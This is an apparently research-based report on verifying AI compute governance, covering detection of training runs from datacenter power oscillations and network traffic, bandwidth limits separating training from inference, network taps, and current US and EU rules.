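A meter on a data center's power supply records only the total, but step-by-step training makes that total rise and fall. Thousands of GPUs compute at nearly full power, then wait together for the averaged gradients. While they wait, their power draw can fall close to idle. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, published readings from a large production job whose power varied mainly at frequencies between 0.2 and 3 Hz, or one cycle every third of a second to five seconds. They write that in extreme cases a single data center's draw can swing by tens of megawatts. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) reports that inference does not create similar patterns.

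*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* tests whether a verifier could use this cycle to detect training. In its simulated data center, a training step takes between 0.67 and 2 seconds, and power drops by about 30% while the GPUs synchronize. Step length drifts during a run because every step waits for the slowest machine, and machines slow down when they overheat or their network links get congested. This drift makes runs harder to detect with a test that looks for a fixed frequency. One such test detected 98% of runs when the frequency was steady, but only 23% when it wandered by 0.4 Hz.

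The paper's own detector follows the frequency as it moves. It cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures the strength of 23 frequencies in each frame. It then searches for the path from frame to frame that has the highest score:

score = average over frames of [ln(strength / median strength) − frequency steps moved since the last frame]

Suppose one frequency is always 7.4 times as strong as the median. It scores ln 7.4, or about 2, in every frame. If the peak instead moves to the neighboring frequency in every second frame, the average score falls by 0.5, to about 1.5. The threshold for detecting training is about 0.91. In the paper's example of inference, the strongest frequency changes at random, and the best path scores 0.73.

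With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the tracker detected every training run with up to 0.4 Hz of drift, and 96% of runs with the largest drift tested. The meter must take at least two readings per second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading per second, the detection rate fell to 33%.

A 1% false-alarm rate for five-minute windows would mean about three false alarms a day at every site, so the researchers also combined evidence from successive windows. For each window, they calculated p, roughly the share of training-free windows that score at least as high. They then multiplied the values of 1/(2√p) together and raised an alarm once the product exceeded 1,000. A typical window without training has a p of 0.5 and multiplies the product by 0.71. A window that scores higher than all 5,000 comparison windows multiplies it by 35, so two of these in a row are enough to raise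 an alarm. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, this rule raised three false alarms.

All these figures come from simulated data. The researchers took their model of training from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), which bases its settings on published measurements. They built the model of inference themselves and have not compared it with measured power, so the false-alarm rates are less certain than the detection rates.

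The simulated steps are also shorter than many real ones. The tracker searches from 0.3 to 1.7 Hz, which covers steps of 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. NVIDIA's two test jobs fall within that range, but the 6.2-second steps estimated for Llama and the 30-second steps at Alibaba do not. A slow cycle with abrupt changes in power also produces weaker signals at multiples of its frequency, and the tracker might detect one of those. A verifier could extend the search to lower frequencies by using longer frames.

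Power smoothing can hide the training cycle from a facility's meter, even if every GPU on the site synchronizes at every step. Data-center operators have begun to smooth large swings in demand because the swings can damage generators and utilities may limit how quickly a customer's demand can change. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that smoothing software completely removed the training pulses on a region-scale cluster.

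### False alarms and deliberate concealment

The tracker detects a regular cycle in power, but other kinds of work can produce a similar cycle. An appendix to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* tests three decision rules on five simulated loads that do not train a model. These include a non-AI program that repeats a similar cycle, inference with requests arriving in regular waves, and an oscillating power controller. Each rule labeled at least 97% of the traces from every load as training.

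One of the other loads does all the work of a training step and then discards the result. It draws the same power as real training, so power measurements cannot distinguish the two.

Similar false alarms could happen at real sites. The researchers measured an oscillation of 0.31 to 0.45 Hz from the power management of a single A100, an older NVIDIA GPU. The regular load of batch inference could also cause false alarms. A verifier could keep a list of known harmless frequencies for each site, but would first need access to study the hardware.

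Deliberately concealing training reduced its throughput by 28% to 69% in tests at the power cable. In the facility study's small-scale training runs, concealment required 93% to 267% more computation. The detection rate in the hardest cases was still at least 98% at the cable, 43% to 87% with chip counters, and 87% at the simulated facility meter after a day.

### Several islands with separate rhythms

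The facility study covers synchronous training and explicitly excludes runs that don't use it. Its appendix includes a control load called asynchronous training, which the three rules identified in 47%, 59% and 100% of traces. But this load is one job with one cycle, although its frequency drifts and its steps start at slightly irregular times. In actual asynchronous training, or between exchanges in DiLoCo, each group of machines has its own cycle.

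Nobody appears to have measured the power of such a run at a facility meter, but the size of its power swings can be estimated with simple arithmetic. The swings of M islands add up in full if the islands step together, but partly cancel if their timing is unrelated, typically making the total swing smaller by a factor of √M. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (Le Roux Tardif, 2026) uses the same rule for independent jobs at one site. The table shows the results of applying it to a run of fixed size, and all its entries are inferred.

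| Arrangement | Typical swing at a site's meter | Rhythm |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step training at one site | 100% | One cycle |
| Eight islands at one site | About 35% | Up to eight similar cycles |
| Eight islands at eight sites | 12.5% at each site, the full swing of one island | One cycle per site, unrelated to the others |
| 1,250 single-server islands at one site | Less than 3% | Probably no clear cycle |

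The last figure may even be too high, because chips in one server spend little time waiting for one another. In an extreme case from the facility study, a single A100, which exchanges no data with other chips, drew about 370 watts, and its draw varied by only a few watts over the training cycle.

*Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) also finds that starting jobs at different times reduces the swings in their total power but doesn't eliminate them. For several jobs with cycles of about one second, starting at random times instead of together cut the standard deviation of total power from 0.93 to 0.55 megawatts.

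Islands at the same site may not be fully independent. They often share a power limit, and controls that slow the chips when total demand is high can affect every island's timing. Le Roux Tardif's theoretical model predicts that such controls normally push the islands' power peaks apart, but can pull them together if they respond more than half a step late.

A swing about a third as large would probably still be enough for the tracker. In one of the facility study's simulations, nine training and fine-tuning jobs shared a site, each with its own power cycle. The largest used a fifth of the AI power and the others a tenth each, and the tracker flagged every trace. Eight islands with an eighth of the power each would produce a similar trace. However, the simulation did not include a large inference service, whose irregular power draw could hide the weaker cycles. Even a successful detection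 would show only that some training was happening, not that the islands belonged to one run.

When a training run is spread over several sites, step-by-step synchronization can be used to link them to the same run. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) points out that if one job spans several campuses, the power draw of every campus follows the same timing. A grid operator could look for this pattern by comparing readings from the campuses' substations. DiLoCo would remove the shared timing, because each site would step at its own pace between exchanges.

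Plain DiLoCo does leave a slower common rhythm, since all the islands stop for each exchange and restart together. In the worked example, two islands whose steps last 5.00 and 5.05 seconds would start a round in sync, be half a cycle apart after 50 steps, and be back in sync after about 100, when the next exchange begins. Their combined swing would fade and return once every 500 seconds.

The pauses themselves can be easier to measure. Covenant-72B's pauses averaged 70 seconds, long enough for a meter on the server to record the drop in power even at one reading a minute. Streaming DiLoCo and Decoupled DiLoCo keep the chips working during exchanges, so they should produce no such drop.

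Even a verifier who had found all the islands would struggle to estimate the size of the run from their total energy without the operator's cooperation, because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the voltage and the data. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much undeclared computation a perfect power meter could fail to rule out. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in its declared number format. Under the tightest conditions, which include letting the verifier re-run the declared work, it was 0.059 times that capacity.

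## Calculations behind bandwidth limits and network monitoring rules

The detectors described so far have to infer what a cluster is doing from its traffic or power use. A bandwidth limit makes that inference unnecessary. If the links between groups of chips are slow enough, each group can still answer users' questions, but the groups can't train a large model together. An inspector then only has to check that the slow links are in place.

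Restrictions on bandwidth or latency are common in proposals for international agreements on AI. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, found them in five of the eight proposals they compared. One of the five, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is a draft treaty that allows these restrictions to separate permitted inference from prohibited training.

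### A limit for a 405-billion-parameter model

The most detailed calculation is in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. They based it on Llama 3.1, Meta's model with 405 billion parameters. Meta did most of the training on 128 groups of 128 H100 GPUs. Each group, which Scher and Thiergart call a pod, held one copy of the model.

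At 2 bytes per parameter, the gradient is 810 GB, and a training step takes 6.2 seconds. A pod that sends its gradient to a central server at every step and gets the average back therefore needs

810 GB / 6.2 s ≈ 131 GB/s in each direction.

A ring all-reduce would need almost twice as much, so this is a cautious estimate of what training requires.

For inference, they started from Meta's figure of about 5,000 tokens per second when 16 GPUs read prompts, which scales to 40,000 for a pod of 128. The model knows 128,000 different tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify one. The pod then needs

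40,000 × 17 / 8 = 85,000 bytes per second, or 85 KB/s.

Writing text is slower than reading it and needs only about 17 KB/s. Even using the higher figure for reading, training needs 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference.

Communication-efficient training narrows this gap. Scher and Thiergart assumed, based on early DiLoCo results, that a pod could exchange updates 100 times less often. They also assumed that compression could make each update 100 times smaller, based on a fine-tuning experiment that achieved 117-fold compression. Together, these assumptions reduce the required bandwidth by a factor of 10,000, to 13.1 MB/s, which is only about 150 times what inference needs.

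They suggest a limit of 1 Mbit/s, or 125 KB/s, in each direction. This is about 1.5 times the bandwidth the tokens need and a hundredth of what the compressed training run needs, so the run would take roughly 100 times as long. They present the number as an illustration and say setting a real limit would require detailed work with developers.

The limit would also make loading a model very slow. Copying Llama's 810 GB into a pod at 125 KB/s would take 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart propose a physical switch that occasionally restores full speed, for example once every 48 hours. Cameras and inspections would confirm the switch's position.

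The scheme does not restrict training inside a pod, so the limit constrains only the largest runs. Llama's training speed of 2.6 million tokens per second works out to about 3.9 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second for each H100. At that speed, one pod would need more than six years to reach 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, but less than four months to match the compute used to train Covenant-72B.

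### The training estimate against newer methods

Scher and Thiergart wrote their report in November 2024, before Streaming DiLoCo and SparseLoCo were published. The table applies the communication reductions from later methods to a Llama pod. Compression is relative to 16-bit gradients, and the table includes only the data the pod sends.

| Method | Message smaller by | Steps between exchanges | Total saving | Llama pod would send |
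|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming DiLoCo | 4 times | 100 | 400-fold | 330 MB/s |
| SparseLoCo, short interval | 60 times | 15 | 900-fold | 150 MB/s |
| SparseLoCo, long interval | 20 times | 100 | 2,000-fold | 65 MB/s |
| Covenant-72B | 73 times | 30 | 2,200-fold | 60 MB/s |
| Assumed for the limit | 100 times | 100 | 10,000-fold | 13 MB/s |

The assumption has held up well. Covenant-72B's messages were 73 times smaller than 16-bit gradients (146 times smaller than 32-bit ones), but its participants exchanged them every 30 steps. The two rows for SparseLoCo show that the savings from smaller messages and less frequent exchanges don't simply multiply. Scher and Thiergart acknowledged that multiplying the two factors was imprecise, and so far doing so has overstated how much communication can be cut.

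The weaker assumption is that every pod resembles Meta's. A pod with fewer chips takes longer per step, so it needs less bandwidth. Covenant participants, some with as few as eight GPUs, each trained for 20 minutes and then sent about 2 GB. Under a 1 Mbit/s limit, that upload would take about 4.4 hours, making the run about 13 times slower rather than 100 times. Receiving the other participants' updates, up to 37 GB, would take more than three days, so the limit on incoming data would have slowed this run far more.

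A regulator could deal with this by setting the limit per chip. Eight GPUs would get a sixteenth of the 1 Mbit/s allowed for 128, and at that rate even the upload would take about three days. Inference also needs less bandwidth on fewer chips, so a proportional limit needn't hurt it.

### The inference estimate against newer figures

The estimate for inference is more outdated. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) assumes that a large inference cluster at full capacity handles 2,000 tokens per GPU per second, more than six times the Llama figure. At that rate, a pod of 128 GPUs would handle 256,000 tokens per second and need 544 KB/s at 17 bits per token, over four times the proposed limit.

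Real services also send far more than 17 bits per token. When a chatbot streams its answer word by word, the software usually wraps each token in a formatted message, which Cankaya and colleagues put at about 200 bytes. With that packaging, the pod would send 51 MB/s, almost four times what Scher and Thiergart assumed for compressed training, and the gap on which the limit depends would disappear.

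It would come back if the pod sent bare, compressed tokens and a computer outside the limit added the packaging. Scher and Thiergart expect that compression could bring tokens below one bit each, which looks optimistic for users' prompts. In the scaling-law study by Charles and colleagues, the 10-billion-parameter model had a loss of 2.09. Dividing by ln 2 gives about 3 bits per token, which is roughly what a compressor built on that model would need. At 3 bits each, 256,000 tokens per second would take 96 KB/s and just fit within the limit.

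A limit of 1 Mbit/s is therefore still conceivable for text, but operators would have to redesign how their inference servers communicate, and the limit would cost them more than the original figures suggest.

### Workloads that don't fit the calculation

The calculation assumes that pods exchange gradients. In pipeline parallelism, pods instead hold successive layers of one model and exchange intermediate results for each token. In Llama, a pod sends the next one 16,384 16-bit numbers per token in the forward pass and receives a gradient of the same size in the backward pass. Together, these are about 31,000 times the size of the token itself, a large ratio but much smaller than 1.5 million.

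Scher and Thiergart tested this case with a model that uses 5,000 numbers per token. The limit would let through 12.5 tokens per second. Hundredfold compression would raise that to 1,250, which is still about 2,000 times slower than Llama's training. That compression was hypothetical when they wrote, but Agora has since achieved roughly that much in a real run. At 1,250 tokens per second, the 500 billion tokens of Agora's run would still take almost 13 years. Scher and Thiergart also warn that sparser model designs might allow stronger compression.

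Scher and Thiergart are unsure how to handle images and video under the bandwidth limit, since a 1 MB picture would occupy the whole pod's connection for eight seconds. They suggest keeping many pods text-only and supervising the others more closely, or letting models receive images but produce only text. They admit that blocking image generation would be costly.

**Generating training data.** If a training run spends most of its computation producing text for the model to learn from, most of the run is inference, which the limit doesn't slow. *INTELLECT-2* is already a step toward this kind of run. But the machines still need fresh copies of the model. One copy of a 32-billion-parameter model at 16 bits is 64 GB and would take about six days to arrive at 1 Mbit/s. How often an operator may switch to full speed to load a model could therefore matter as much as the limit itself.

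### What a network tap could record

A tap copies the traffic on a link, including its contents. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes taps as one of six largely independent ways to check an operator's claims about its AI work. The operator declares which programs a cluster ran. Taps record a random sample of the data moving between parts of the cluster, and the verifier checks whether the sample fits the declaration.

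A tap would be most informative next to each chip, on its connections to memory and to neighboring chips. Baker and colleagues consider this very difficult, because those connections carry terabytes per second and are often proprietary or built into the same package as the chip. Taps on network cards or switches are more realistic. Each would handle on the order of 100 GB/s, enough to fill a 1 TB drive in ten seconds, so it would have to record samples or analyze the data as it passes.

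In the worked example, a flow record would show that one group sent 35 GB to another in 0.7 seconds, while a tap would hold some of the numbers sent. If the operator has declared the model, the code and the training text, the verifier can recompute part of that step on trusted chips and check whether the numbers match. The verifier could also use the contents to tell a gradient from a KV cache of the same size, which can't be done reliably from a flow record alone.

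Baker and colleagues would also have the taps record kernels, the small programs that GPUs execute, and re-run some of them to confirm what they do. A tap outside the server would probably capture fewer kernels because it would miss the traffic inside the server.

Infrequent synchronization makes the links between islands easier to record. In the worked example, an ordinary data-parallel group sends 605 TB a day and a DiLoCo island sends 6 TB, so a verifier would need only six 1 TB drives to store everything an island sends in a day. If the tap keeps only a sample, copying one packet in a hundred would preserve about 0.35 GB of every exchange, whereas recording one random second in a hundred would miss nearly all the exchanges.

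Taps also have serious problems. If the data is encrypted, the operator would have to share keys with chips that both sides trust. The operator would also worry that the taps could be used to steal its models, so both sides would need to inspect the devices and restrict what they transmit. No one yet has a complete method for proving from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem.

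Cankaya and colleagues propose a tap at the data center's connection to the outside world that avoids handing over the contents. It computes a hash of all traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The verifier keeps the hashes and the operator keeps the data. Later, the verifier picks records at random and the operator has to produce the originals for checking in a secure facility. If a fraction f of the records is false, k random checks find at least one of them with probability

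1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. An island that trains with partners at other sites has to send its updates through its external connection, so the operator would have to account for each exchange, however rare. The design still needs testing on real hardware.

### The dispute over traffic monitoring

Researchers disagree about how useful network traffic will remain for detecting training as training needs less of it. Scher and Thiergart think better training methods are unlikely to completely close the gap between the traffic from sending gradients and the traffic from sending tokens, so a bandwidth limit could keep working if regulators revise it. They are less confident in classifiers trained on one country's machines and applied to another's, which they expect a determined state could fool.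 They would rather have inspectors briefly see the code and record what approved workloads look like on the operator's own hardware.

Baker and colleagues consider workload classification only a supplement because the labels "training" and "inference" are too coarse for many rules, which may depend on what kind of model the operator trained or how the operator tested it. They think taps could eventually support a full layer of verification.

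Koopmanschap and Barten expect network measurements, together with inspectors, cameras, power measurements and re-runs of declared work, to be sufficient at known facilities. If doubt remains, the authorities can cut the power. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared facilities to fail first, because small ones look like ordinary buildings.

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026), also from MIRI, judges that monitoring internet traffic is likely ineffective against determined developers. Rahman favors chip tracking and whistleblower programs.

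These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different observers. Pessimism seems justified for someone watching the internet, who doesn't know where the chips are and for whom one island's traffic can be small enough to pass for an ordinary customer's. A cloud provider knows who rents its chips, how many and for how long, and can take readings at every switch, so traffic is still useful evidence about a known customer. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that classification becomes less accurate when a run spans several providers.

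None of the proposals has had a trial against real communication-efficient training. The evidence on each side is calculation and expert judgment.

### What the law requires

As of December 2026, no rule in force appears to require cloud providers to classify workloads from network traffic.

The US came closest with Executive Order 14110, which required providers to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second with networks faster than 100 Gbit/s. Another order revoked it in January 2025. Even this rule covered the bandwidth of the equipment, not what a customer sent over it. The draft treaty has a similar test, in which 25 Gbit/s between machines is one sign that chips form a single cluster. Google's run between regions used 2 to 5 Gbit/s, so a definition based on bandwidth alone would have treated its sites as separate.

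The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and gives the model's developer extra duties. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found in April 2026 that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical way to check them. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that existing compute rules were written for training and typically make no assumptions about inference. The difference between training and inference therefore matters legally, but the rules rely on developers to say which they are doing.

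Newer US rules concern the customer's identity. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, introduced a rule on remote access to advanced chips on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around chip export restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the license requirement covers advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

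A January 2026 rule on selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China and Macau works similarly. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists what an exporter must submit, including the buyer's procedures for checking its customers and the names of intended remote users in China, Russia and six other places. To comply with such rules, a provider needs ownership records and a chip count, and a traffic classifier wouldn't help produce either.

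### What follows for a cloud provider

A provider that still wants to know which customers are training, because of its own policies or a future law, should begin with chip-hours, which communication-efficient training doesn't affect. At the speed of Llama's training, reaching the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations takes about 7.2 million H100-hours, or 3,300 GPUs for three months. A customer far below that can't have passed the threshold on this provider's machines, regardless of its traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a threshold.

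The provider needs longer records for the customers that remain. One minute of flow records was enough for the ordinary jobs at Huawei, but ten exchanges would have taken about three and a half hours in Covenant-72B's run and twelve hours in OpenDiLoCo's. A full day of records would cover both and also help with schedules that vary. The provider only needs to keep a day of records for traffic between a customer's groups of servers and traffic leaving the cluster.

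Combining different records would help more than perfecting any one of them. Chip counters or power readings can suggest that a server is training. Flow records show which servers exchange data, and scheduling records show which servers a customer rented together and when they started and stopped. If one customer has eight equal-sized groups of servers that all seem to be training and all pause at the same moments, the groups are probably working on one run, even if they look like eight separate jobs in a one-minute flow record.

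A separate check of the flow records could remove most false alarms. In the earlier example of a large provider, the counter-based classifier flagged 99 windows with training and 303 without. If the second check confirmed 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false ones, about 89 real and 15 false flags would remain, so 86% of the flags would be right instead of 25%. These confirmation rates are invented, since nobody has measured such a check. The calculation also assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but regular batch inference might cause false flags in both.

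No combination of records can show the size of a run that continues at another company, so the provider has to ask the customer. Useful questions are whether the job exchanges model updates with chips elsewhere, how many sites take part, how large the model is and how often the sites synchronize. Large customers with ordinary reasons for spreading a run should find these easy to answer, though some will consider the model's size a trade secret.

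The provider can also check the customer's answers against network traffic. If a customer declares a 10-billion-parameter model, eight islands and an exchange every hundred 5-second steps, each island should send about 35 GB every 500 seconds. Checking for a known schedule is much easier than searching for an unknown one. A mismatch is a reason to question the customer again before considering a report. The provider can confirm only its own share this way. To confirm the total, it would need the other providers to confirm their shares, and no rule now in force appears to require that.
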